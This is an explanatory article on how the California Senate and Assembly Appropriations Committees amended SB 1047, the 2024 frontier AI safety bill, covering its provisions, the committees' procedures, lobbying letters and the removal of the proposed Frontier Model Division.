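# How California's Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Changed SB 1047

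## The bill and the two committees that reviewed its cost

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

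Each house's Appropriations Committee reviews what a bill would cost the state, and SB 1047 had to pass that committee before the full house could vote on it. The Senate committee deleted some provisions in May. The Assembly committee passed a much larger set of amendments in August, several of which had no obvious connection to state spending.

### What SB 1047 required in spring 2024

The bill applied only to very large models. As amended on 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a computer's elementary arithmetic steps), or using enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Two weeks after the Senate voted, the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)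 added a test of $100 million in computing costs and dropped the performance test.

A developer's duties depended on whether its model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause certain extreme harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out.

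Early versions handled this question with a "positive safety determination". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text, defines this as a developer's finding that it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model has a hazardous capability or comes close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Before training a covered model, every developer had to decide whether it could make that determination. On 16 April Wiener replaced the phrase with "limited duty exemption". The test stayed the same, but developers could now choose whether to apply it. A model qualified, for example, if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and was no more capable in general. A developer who claimed the exemption in good faith but was wrong could avoid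 liability by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and shutting the model off until it complied.

The change was easy to miss. When an industry coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May to oppose the bill, it still described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training. The Software & Information Industry Association posted the letter (SIIA, 2024).

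Before training a model, developers without an exemption had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to promptly shut down every copy they controlled, follow applicable state and federal guidance, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from one. It also had to describe tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and a similar prohibition applied to release. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

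The bill relied on sworn statements from developers. A developer claiming an exemption had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury, which made a knowingly false statement a crime. A developer without an exemption had to certify its compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Because these requirements expanded the crime of perjury, the bill formally imposed a program on local governments. California's constitution normally requires the state to reimburse the cost of such programs, but the bill invoked an exception for costs that arise from creating or changing a crime. The state therefore owed no reimbursement for the perjury clause, which a fiscal committee later removed.

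The certifications would have gone to a new office, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state Department of Technology. The April text gave it fourteen duties:

- **Oversight of developers.** It would review the annual certifications and publish summaries, publish anonymized incident reports, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations.
- **Standards.** It would issue guidance and best practices, run an optional accreditation scheme for outside certifiers, publish technical thresholds for covered models and exemptions by July 2026, and review its guidance at least every two years.
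- **Advice to government.** It would help the Legislature with AI bills on request, monitor AI risks and markets, draft model jury instructions, describe the AI events that might amount to a state of emergency, and appoint a committee to advise the Governor on declaring one.
- **Work with industry.** It would set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, and appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI.

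The division's fourteenth duty was to raise its own money by charging fees, including one for each certification, high enough to cover its reasonable costs and no higher. On paper, AI developers would therefore pay for their own oversight. The fees would go into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, from which the division could spend only what the Legislature appropriated.

The bill's other new undertaking was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The Department of Technology was to hire consultants to plan and create it. This section was drafted more cautiously. It would take effect only if a future budget act funded it, and it allowed the department to accept private donations.

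The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue a developer for violations. Until 16 April, the text had required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause. A court could order a model and its weights deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that never wrote a safety protocol could owe a large penalty before any harm occurred. The August amendments limited this pre-harm enforcement, among other changes.

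The Assembly's fiscal committee reviewed a somewhat different bill. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection eliminated the limited duty exemption, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It also moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The division would also have to accredit the third-party auditors that developers would need from 2028, and update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. Any comparison of the two fiscal committees' cost estimates has to account for these changes, because the Assembly's version gave the state more regulatory work.

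### How an Appropriations Committee works

If the Legislature's lawyers, the Legislative Counsel, mark a bill as "fiscal", it goes to Appropriations after the policy committees pass it. According to Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*, the reasons for marking a bill fiscal include a substantial expenditure of state money or a substantial loss of revenue, and about 80 percent of bills go to Appropriations.

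Committee staff then write an analysis of the bill's cost, which the public can normally read before the hearing. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the committee places the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it later decides on in a single hearing.

Accounts of the threshold vary. Micheli's *Frequently Asked Questions about Actions by Appropriations Committees* (2024) gives $50,000 for the Senate and $150,000 for the Assembly. The Senate committee's chair, Anna Caballero, told a hearing in August 2024 that the threshold was "$100,000 or $150,000" of General Fund money, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The committees' written rules for 2025–26 are the better guide. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 in any year from the General Fund, the state's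 main account, and $150,000 from special funds. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set it at $150,000 from any source.

The Senate rules also count costs "notwithstanding any offsetting revenues", so an office expected to run on fees still counts at its full cost. Because SB 1047 proposed a new state division, it was going to the suspense file regardless of what fees the division would charge.

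At a bill's first hearing, witnesses are supposed to talk about money, and the bill's author usually waives the right to present it. According to a CalMatters transcript, Assembly committee chair Buffy Wicks told one hearing that witnesses on such bills could give only their name, organization and position, for no more than 40 minutes in total. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Senate committee voted 7–0 on 6 May to put SB 1047 on its suspense file. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for that day lists Wiener among the seven members.

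Legislators then decide out of public view which bills will survive. According to Capitol Weekly, the chair and the leaders of the house generally make these decisions after hearing from committee members, staff, the bills' authors and other interested parties. Lobbyists try to reach the chair and house leaders too. The Governor's Department of Finance has positions on many more of the bills in August than in May.

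The committee then holds the suspense hearing, with no testimony and hardly any debate. It can pass a bill unchanged, pass it with amendments, or hold it in committee, which normally kills it. The Assembly committee announces the result for every bill, including those it holds. The Senate committee announces only the bills it passes, so a senator's bill can die there without an announcement or a vote.

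When a bill passes with changes, the chair may announce little more than "do pass as amended". The changes have already been negotiated, and with several hundred bills to get through, nobody explains them. Staff then turn them into legal text. The amended SB 1047 came out on the day of the Senate committee's vote in May, but in August the Assembly committee voted on a Thursday and the new text came out the following Monday. Until then, the public had to rely on summaries such as the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which said the bill's text would be updated "in the coming days". Senate staff may also add new cost figures to their analysis in an addendum, as they did that May in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1327 (Glazer)* (2024), on an unrelated tax bill.

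### Whose amendments, and why policy changes at a fiscal stage

The California Legislature distinguishes author's amendments from committee amendments. Author's amendments come from the legislator who carries the bill. Under the Senate committee's rules, the author has the Legislative Counsel draft them, signs a copy and submits them before a deadline. Members adopt committee amendments at a hearing, and the committee's staff prepare the text.

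Author amendments and committee amendments can be hard to tell apart in practice. A bill's author may offer changes because a committee chair asked for them. According to a transcript published by CalMatters (2024), Wiener told the Senate Governmental Organization Committee in April that he had discussed the bill with the chair of the Judiciary Committee and had "subsequently agreed to amendments". An author can also negotiate changes that a committee then adopts as its own. The official history records the August changes as a committee vote of "do pass as amended", while the sponsors' summary describes the same package as "author amendments". Neither label shows who wanted a given change, or who would have blocked the bill without it.

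The rules don't limit a fiscal committee's amendments to fiscal matters, either. They mostly limit what witnesses may discuss. Under the Assembly committee's rules, it considers "all of a bill's effects and implications", even though regular hearings deal only with cost. If an author offers amendments that make major policy changes, the chair may have the bill sent back to a policy committee, but does not have to. RCRC (2023), an association of rural California counties, notes that bills "often (but not always)" leave the suspense file with changes that reduce their cost. Other changes reflect bargaining power, because an author whose bill can die without comment near the end of the session has good reason to accept amendments unrelated to the budget.

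A large state deficit strengthened the committees' position in 2024. On 16 May the two committees held nearly 32 percent of the bills before them, about 7 percent more than the historical average (Gillmore, 2024, *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit*, The Epoch Times). The Senate committee held 87 of 341 bills, including another of Wiener's bills, on psychedelic drugs. SB 1047 was an obvious candidate for trimming because it proposed a new state office and a public computing cluster. Cost was therefore a believable reason to give for changing the bill, but whether it was the actual reason has to be judged separately for each change.

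### The bill's path in 2024

These are the main steps, from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024):

- **7 February:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee passes it with amendments, 9–0.
- **23 April:** The Senate Governmental Organization Committee passes it, 11–0.
- **30 April:** Wiener amends it again before the fiscal hearing.
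- **6 May:** The Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file.
- **16 May:** The same committee passes it with amendments, 5–0.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **5 June:** Wiener amends it in the Assembly.
- **18 June:** The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee passes it with amendments, 8–0.
- **2 July:** The Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it with amendments, 9–1.
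- **7 August:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file.
- **15 August:** The same committee passes it with amendments, 11–3.
- **22 August:** The Assembly amends it once more on the floor.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- **29 August:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it.

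## The Senate Appropriations Committee, May 2024

### The 6 May hearing

The Senate Appropriations Committee first heard SB 1047 on 6 May 2024. It had 99 bills on its agenda that morning, and all but three were candidates for the suspense file. Wiener and the other legislators with suspense candidates waived the right to present their bills.

According to the transcript published by CalMatters, Caballero announced at the start that Wiener would sit in for Senator Angelique Ashby that day, which is why the agenda lists him as a member of the committee considering his own bill. The substitution probably didn't affect the outcome, because sending a costly bill to the suspense file is routine and Ashby had returned when the committee decided on the bill ten days later.

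The Department of Finance told the committee that it had no file on any of that day's bills, and it sent no one to testify. The Newsom administration therefore took no public position on SB 1047's cost at this hearing.

Chris Micheli, representing the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, was the only person who spoke about the bill. He supported it in a single sentence that didn't mention money. Caballero then moved the bill to the suspense file "without objection". LegiScan records this as a 7–0 vote, but there was no roll call on the bill at that point, so the record is weak evidence of what the members thought of it.

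The Los Angeles chamber's support is a little surprising, because the California Chamber of Commerce, a separate organization, was among the bill's main opponents. Micheli seems to have meant what he said about SB 1047, though, because later in the same hearing he spoke for Ashby's SB 970, another AI bill, saying the chamber was "also in support of this AI Bill". The Los Angeles chamber didn't sign the business coalition's opposition letter two days later. It also isn't on the support or opposition list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's earlier analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces. These documents neither confirm nor contradict Micheli's statement.

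Committee staff issued fiscal analyses of SB 1047 on 3 May and 16 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). But nobody gave a dollar figure at either of the committee's hearings on the bill. The opponents' only public dollar figure came in a letter.

### The business coalition's letter of 8 May

On 8 May, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce sent the committee a letter, posted by SIIA (2024), on behalf of ten business groups, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Daylami copied the Governor's legislative staff, Wiener's office and the committee's consultants. The public hearing had taken place, so a letter was one of the few ways left to reach the committee's members.

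Most of the letter had nothing to do with the state budget. The fiscal argument came in the last paragraph, where the coalition predicted costs "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars" and named the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute as the sources. The coalition gave no breakdown and cited no agency. It also warned that California would lose tax revenue if the bill drove AI investment elsewhere. The coalition wanted the bill to fail, so its figure cannot replace an official estimate. CalCompute would have gone ahead only if a later budget funded it, so it is doubtful that its cost belonged in the total.

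The coalition's policy objections were much more detailed:

- **The developer's duties.** The coalition called the bill's standards vague and sometimes impossible to meet. A developer couldn't know, for example, how close a model could come to having a hazardous capability before it lost its exemption, or how large a "reasonable margin for safety" had to be. The coalition also objected to counting capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.
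- **Liability.** The bill put nearly all the responsibility on developers, even when someone else misused their models. The coalition wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm. It argued that developers would otherwise be reluctant to release open-source models, because they can't monitor or shut down every copy.
- **Penalties.** Developers would have to swear to safety findings under penalty of perjury, although the coalition thought the required certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It also objected to fines based on a model's development cost, and to recent amendments that expressly allowed punitive damages.
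- **The Frontier Model Division.** The coalition described the division's remit as "ambiguous and ambitious". It feared that the division's tests and benchmarks would conflict with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency already working on AI safety guidance. It also wanted developers to keep sensitive documents themselves instead of sending them to the state.

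The letter's opening summary used the old term "positive safety determination", but the coalition knew that Wiener had replaced it with "limited duty exemption". It dismissed the change as "a distinction without a difference", because developers without an exemption faced the same duties as before.

The coalition thought other April amendments had made the bill worse. It particularly objected that Wiener had expanded the division's already "sweeping" responsibilities by requiring it to publish technical thresholds. So when the committee met on 16 May, the division faced criticism over both its expected cost and the breadth of its responsibilities.

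### The vote on 16 May

Caballero opened the suspense hearing by telling members that the next couple of years would be difficult and that the state had to live within its means, according to the CalMatters transcript. She also thanked colleagues who had "worked really hard to try to reduce the costs" of their bills.

She then went through the bills in alphabetical order by author, which put Wiener's near the end. For SB 1047, she announced a motion of "do pass, as amended", with amendments from the author "to delete specified provisions" relating to the Frontier Model Division. She didn't name the provisions or give a reason for deleting them. The committee called the roll and moved on.

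The bill passed 5–0. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists all five Democrats as voting yes: Caballero, Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford and Aisha Wahab. The two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote, although Caballero had noted at the start that every member was present. A California committee needs a majority of its full membership to pass a bill, so not voting had the same effect on the outcome as voting no, without putting either senator on record against the bill.

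Caballero's wording suggests that the committee added no changes of its own. For another of Wiener's bills, SB 960, she listed the amendments made "per the author" and then announced another one separately. For SB 1047, she announced only the author's amendments. The committee may still have requested changes privately.

### What the amendments changed

The deletions were narrow. The Legislative Counsel's digest, the summary that opens every version of a California bill, is the same in the 30 April and 16 May versions reproduced by CalMatters. The amended bill still included CalCompute and created the Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. The division would still review developers' annual certifications, publish summaries of its findings and charge fees, which would go into a dedicated fund.

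The division also kept its power to issue guidance. The next version of the bill, published on 5 June, shows both the new wording and the wording Wiener was replacing, so it also largely shows the bill as it stood after 16 May. That version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), still required developers to follow the division's guidance, send it their safety protocols and report safety incidents to it.

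These duties connected the division most directly to developers, so the deleted provisions probably came from the rest of its fourteen duties, which included drafting model jury instructions, monitoring AI markets, helping the Legislature with bills and running confidential forums for industry. Neither Caballero's announcement nor the digest specifies which of them Wiener removed. Wiener could also have deleted only part of a duty.

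The committee kept the perjury clause, including Wiener's extension of it a few weeks earlier. In the 8 April version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a developer had to swear under penalty of perjury only when it claimed that its model was safe enough to be exempt from the main requirements. The annual certification, for developers whose models didn't qualify for the exemption, had no such wording. By 30 April, developers had to make both certifications under penalty of perjury.

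The committee also left the developer's standard of duty unchanged. Safety protocols still had to provide "reasonable assurance", and developers could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. To qualify for the limited duty exemption, they had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Wiener softened the exemption test in June, after the bill had left the Senate.

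The May amendments did very little to address the objections in the coalition's letter. They reduced the responsibilities of an office the coalition considered too powerful, but the office could still write guidance that might conflict with NIST's, and developers still had to send it sensitive documents. The amendments also left in place the perjury clause, the civil penalties and the rule about capabilities brought out by outside experts.

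The bill's definition of a safety incident changed around this time, though it's unclear exactly when. One of the smaller complaints in the coalition's letter was that the definition included "unsafe behavior" without explaining what that meant. The 5 June text instead refers to behavior that "materially increases the risk" of someone using a hazardous capability. Caballero did not mention this change on 16 May.

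### Cost-cutting and other explanations

The committee most likely made the deletions to save money. The state had a large deficit, and Caballero had just praised senators for making their bills cheaper. Fewer duties would mean less work for the division's staff. The planned fees wouldn't have removed the pressure to cut costs, because the committee doesn't subtract fees from a bill's cost.

The committee made similar changes to several other bills that morning. It amended Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, to remove a registry that the Department of Technology would have run. It passed SB 1100, on discrimination involving driver's licenses, after deleting enforcement by the Civil Rights Department. It also amended Becker's SB 1288, which would have set up a working group on AI in schools, to reduce the number of the group's meetings.

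The committee did not require every AI bill to give up some state work in order to pass. SB 893, which would have created a state AI research hub, and SB 892, on standards for the state's own AI contracts, both passed 7–0 without amendment, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024). The committee held Ashby's SB 970.

To cut costs, the committee reduced the division's duties but left CalCompute alone, although a public computing cluster could easily cost more than a small office. The division's duties were mandatory, whereas the Legislature could pass SB 1047 and then decline to pay for the cluster. Cutting the duties was therefore a more direct way to reduce what the bill committed the state to do.

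Wiener may also have wanted to placate the coalition, which had complained about the division's growing list of duties eight days before. If so, he offered it very little, because most of the coalition's letter was about developers' obligations and the consequences of failing to meet them, and the amendments Caballero announced didn't change those parts of the bill. Wiener may also have decided for himself that some of the fourteen duties weren't worth defending. The timing fits any of these explanations, and they could all be partly true.

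Nobody at the hearing gave a reason for the deletions or said how much money they saved. Still, the amendments look like ordinary cost-cutting, because they took some work away from a proposed state office and left the bill's requirements for developers in place. The Assembly Appropriations Committee made a much larger change in August, when it removed the proposed office from the bill entirely.

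### The Senate floor vote

The amended bill reached the Senate floor within days. On 21 May the Senate passed it 32–1 despite the business coalition's opposition and sent it to the Assembly. The other seven senators did not vote.

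## Pressure for changes before the Assembly vote, June to early August 2024

### The bill that reached the fiscal committee

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 June, before any Assembly committee had heard it. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter from a government relations firm, described the changes as a response to industry complaints. He added the $100 million cost test and softened the test for the limited duty exemption. Developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The California Legislature's 5 June text defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Wiener also lowered the maximum fines by tying them to the cost of computing power alone, and called the bill a "work in progress".

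The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee removed the exemption on 18 June. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but couldn't test them until it was trained. The committee's staff agreed, according to the analysis reproduced by CalMatters. But the committee's solution was not what the Chamber wanted, since every developer of a covered model now had to meet the bill's full requirements.

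Other changes that day did help developers. The committee's version no longer barred them from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, though it barred them from using such a model commercially or releasing it. Developers also had to be able to shut down just the copies they controlled. Having to shut down copies outside their control had been a major worry for open-source developers.

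The committee gave the Frontier Model Division power to change the definition of a covered model by regulation from 2027. Staff thought the threshold of 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that computing power, and models of their size might one day be dangerous. It was also possible that models trained with 10^26 operations would turn out to be harmless.

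Staff were more worried about fine-tuning, where someone trains an existing model further on new data. Under the committee's version, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". But OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples could start to change a model's behavior. Staff estimated this at about 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with the 13 trillion that leaked figures suggested OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The division could revise the fine-tuning threshold too, but it couldn't change the $100 million test.

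The committee put the division under the new Board of Frontier Models because the division would now help decide who had to comply and how strictly. The Governor would appoint members from industry, academia and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one member each.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee made further changes on 2 July. Developers would still need yearly outside audits from 2028, but the division would only publish guidance on how to conduct them, not accredit the auditors. The committee also let the Labor Commissioner sue over whistleblower violations, and protected employees who reported a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law.

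The 3 July text of the bill, which went to the Appropriations Committee, still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year after that. It also still allowed the state, starting in 2026, to seek fines for violations that had hurt nobody.

The division had also gained new duties after losing others in the Senate. The 5 June text omits three duties that were in the April version: helping the Legislature with AI bills, monitoring AI risks and markets, and running confidential forums for developers. The Senate committee probably deleted these in May, because they don't appear even in the wording that the June text shows Wiener removing. None of them came back, but Wiener required the division to publish inflation-adjusted dollar thresholds, and the Assembly committees made it responsible for the regulations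 and the audit guidance.

The regulations mattered most because by July they let the division change the legal definition of a covered model. In the spring it could only issue guidance on which models were covered. The division's other guidance became weaker, though, because developers had to "implement" it under the June text but only "consider" it under the July text.

### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to Wiener in late July. Its position was "support if amended", meaning it did not support the July text but would support the bill with its proposed changes.

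Anthropic's main argument was that it was too early for the state to prescribe safety practices, because AI safety was a young field and companies were still working out which tests and safeguards were effective. The state could easily choose the wrong practices and leave developers doing paperwork that didn't improve safety. The company wanted developers to write their own safety protocols and to be liable if a bad one led to a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to write good ones.

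Anthropic asked for these changes:

- **Pre-harm enforcement.** The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- **Reasonable care.** If a catastrophe did happen, the quality of the developer's protocol would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care.
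- **Frontier Model Division.** The bill would abolish the division, which Anthropic thought unnecessary once the state stopped prescribing practices. The Government Operations Agency would take over the threshold for covered models.
- **Contents of the protocol.** Developers would have to explain their approach to safety, but the bill would not dictate particular procedures.
- **Publication.** Developers would publish a redacted protocol and show the Attorney General the full version on request.
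- **Perjury.** The bill would drop criminal penalties, because well-meaning experts still disagreed about best practice and civil penalties were enough.
- **Critical harm.** The definition would exclude military and intelligence operations, and catastrophes in which AI played only a marginal part.
- **Court orders.** Courts could restrict the model that contributed to a harm, but not a developer's older or unrelated models.
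- **Cloud customers.** Operators of computing clusters would no longer have to identify and assess large customers, since the federal government had proposed similar rules.
- **Prices.** The bill would drop its requirement for uniform, public prices for computing power and model access, which had little to do with catastrophic risk.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection would cover reports of false statements or of failure to follow the protocol, and the new provisions would not extend to contractors.

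Most of these requests would have reduced developers' obligations or the state's power over them. The request for publication would have added a duty, because the July text required developers to send their protocols to the division but not to publish them.

Liability's weakness is that it applies only after the harm. A company that caused mass casualties might be unable to pay the damages, and a company that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may spend little to avoid being sued for one. The Privacy Committee's analysis had already quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. Anthropic's proposal partly met this objection by letting the state sue a developer that had no protocol or ignored its own. But a developer could publish a poor protocol, follow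 it and face no penalty until harm occurred, unless the risk was already imminent.

### What other critics wanted

By July more than 100 companies and organizations had registered opposition to the bill, according to the Judiciary Committee analysis on CalMatters. Many were start-ups, and others included the start-up investor Y Combinator, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and IBM. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, whose lobbyist had spoken for the bill in May, now opposed it.

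Among the large companies, Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, while Meta registered only "concerns". Google's main complaint was that the bill unreasonably held developers responsible for all misuse of their models, when they could add safeguards but couldn't foresee everything other people might do. Microsoft made a similar argument and suggested voluntary standards for lower-risk uses of AI. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the state to regulate dangerous applications, such as autonomous weapons and controls for critical infrastructure, instead of the models.

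Start-ups and open-source developers worried about liability too. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that small companies couldn't bear the legal risk, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they might be held liable for what others did with them. Academic researchers asked for an exemption because compliance would use up limited research budgets and the shutdown requirement could hinder open collaboration. The life sciences industry wanted an exemption from the shutdown requirement because hospitals use AI in diagnosis and patient monitoring, and a sudden shutdown could disrupt care.

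More prominent critics spoke out just before the fiscal hearing. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* on 6 August that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source development. The next day Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected existing problems such as misinformation and discrimination. The following week, SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) reported that the bill had angered federal lawmakers as well as people in Silicon Valley.

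Some groups wanted a bill that was tougher on AI companies. Oakland Privacy and the American Economic Liberties Project offered to support SB 1047 if it let people sue developers themselves instead of depending on the Attorney General. Oakland Privacy also wanted outside experts to review developers' safety findings. The American Economic Liberties Project wanted stricter conflict-of-interest rules because it feared collusion between the Frontier Model Division and the companies the Division would oversee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wanted a private right to sue, but would have preferred a bill that only created CalCompute.

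### How supporters replied

Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in an open letter at the start of July. He said developers would not go to prison for failing to predict a harm, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. He also said that start-ups were exempt unless they spent more than $100 million training a model, and that the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

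The July text supports Wiener's claims about perjury and shutdowns, but only partly supports his claims about start-ups. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and the text set no minimum cost for that. The text also left some concerns about open models unresolved. A developer still had to take reasonable steps to stop modified versions of its model from causing critical harm, and "covered model derivatives" included versions that other people had fine-tuned below that threshold. The Privacy Committee's staff doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning.

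The Privacy Committee's analysis defended the bill more bluntly, calling its requirements "not onerous" and noting that the required risk assessments largely matched what leading developers already claimed to do. That is a good answer to complaints about the cost of testing, but it doesn't address Anthropic's objection to the state having the power to decide what counted as adequate testing.

About thirty research groups, companies and investors also wrote jointly in support, asking the state to make sure that the few companies building extremely powerful AI "take reasonable care" to prevent very serious harm. These supporters were already using the language of negligence law, while the bill still required "reasonable assurance". On 7 August the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig published their own letter of support, describing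 the bill as a minimum for effective regulation.

### State costs and the suspense file

Assembly Appropriations staff issued their fiscal analysis on 5 August, according to BillSponsor. The bill they analyzed required more ongoing work from the state than the version the Senate had passed. The division would have to issue regulations every year from 2027, which involves consulting the public and keeping up with technical research. It would also have to write audit guidance and receive developers' audit reports and certifications. The new board would have an executive officer, and the Labor Commissioner would share enforcement with the Attorney General.

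The division was still supposed to pay for itself through fees, but it would probably have needed other money at first. The only fee the bill specifically mentioned was for submitting a certification, which only developers of covered models had to do. Privacy Committee staff had said in June that even the most advanced existing models were well below the computing threshold, so the division could have had staff and deadlines before it had many companies to charge. Because CalCompute still depended on a future budget, the Assembly's changes to the division and to enforcement were the main new source of unavoidable costs.

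Opponents focused more on the cost to California's economy. In August a California Chamber of Commerce website carried Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), which warned that AI companies might move to other states. It cited a *Forbes* list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, 32 of which were Californian. The list shows how much the state could lose but is weak evidence that SB 1047 would drive those companies away. Most start-ups would never train a covered model, and the bill did not limit its duties to developers based in California.

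The Assembly Appropriations Committee took up the bill on 7 August, at a hearing with 295 bills on the agenda. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the Department of Finance gave cost figures for some bills. For example, it opposed a water-planning bill by Caballero because one department alone expected to spend an extra $2 million a year on it. Lobbyists and residents named dozens of bills during the public comment period, but nobody mentioned SB 1047. The committee placed it on the suspense file, which left Wiener and the bill's critics eight days to negotiate before the vote.

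## The August 2024 Assembly amendments and what became of them

### The hearing on 15 August

The Assembly committee decided on SB 1047 on 15 August, at a hearing with 315 bills on the suspense file. Buffy Wicks opened by saying that the state's budget was still tight and that this affected decisions about which bills moved forward, according to the transcript from CalMatters. When she reached SB 1047, she announced that it would pass with author's amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the CalCompute provisions. She didn't mention the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury or the developer's standard of care, although the amendments changed all of them.

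Wicks was brief about every bill, but she did announce comparable changes to other bills. She told members that one bill would lose the role it gave to the Office of Planning and Research and that a firearm storage bill would lose its criminal penalties. The omission may mean nothing, since she was reading out hundreds of results and had to correct several of them. Still, anyone who relied on the hearing would have thought the changes to SB 1047 were minor.

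The committee did not take a separate roll call on SB 1047. Wicks assigned most bills to one of a few standard voting patterns, and the bill passed on what she called a "B roll call", which FastDemocracy lists as 11–3.

Wiener said in his press release that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying. He said abolishing the division would streamline the bill without much effect on enforcement, which had always belonged to the Attorney General. He also said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. None of his explanations for the main changes involved saving the state money. In August he told KQED that he "would not agree to amendments that would make [the bill] weak".

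The amended text came out on 19 August, and the Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 22 August. The action history does not describe the second round. The California Legislature's final text includes both rounds of amendments, so some of the smaller differences from the July text may date from 22 August.

### Where the division's work went

The August amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's three most important duties would move to the Government Operations Agency. These were updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General.

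The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the Government Operations Agency to take over only the setting of the threshold for covered models, but the agency also became responsible for the guidance and the audit rules. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

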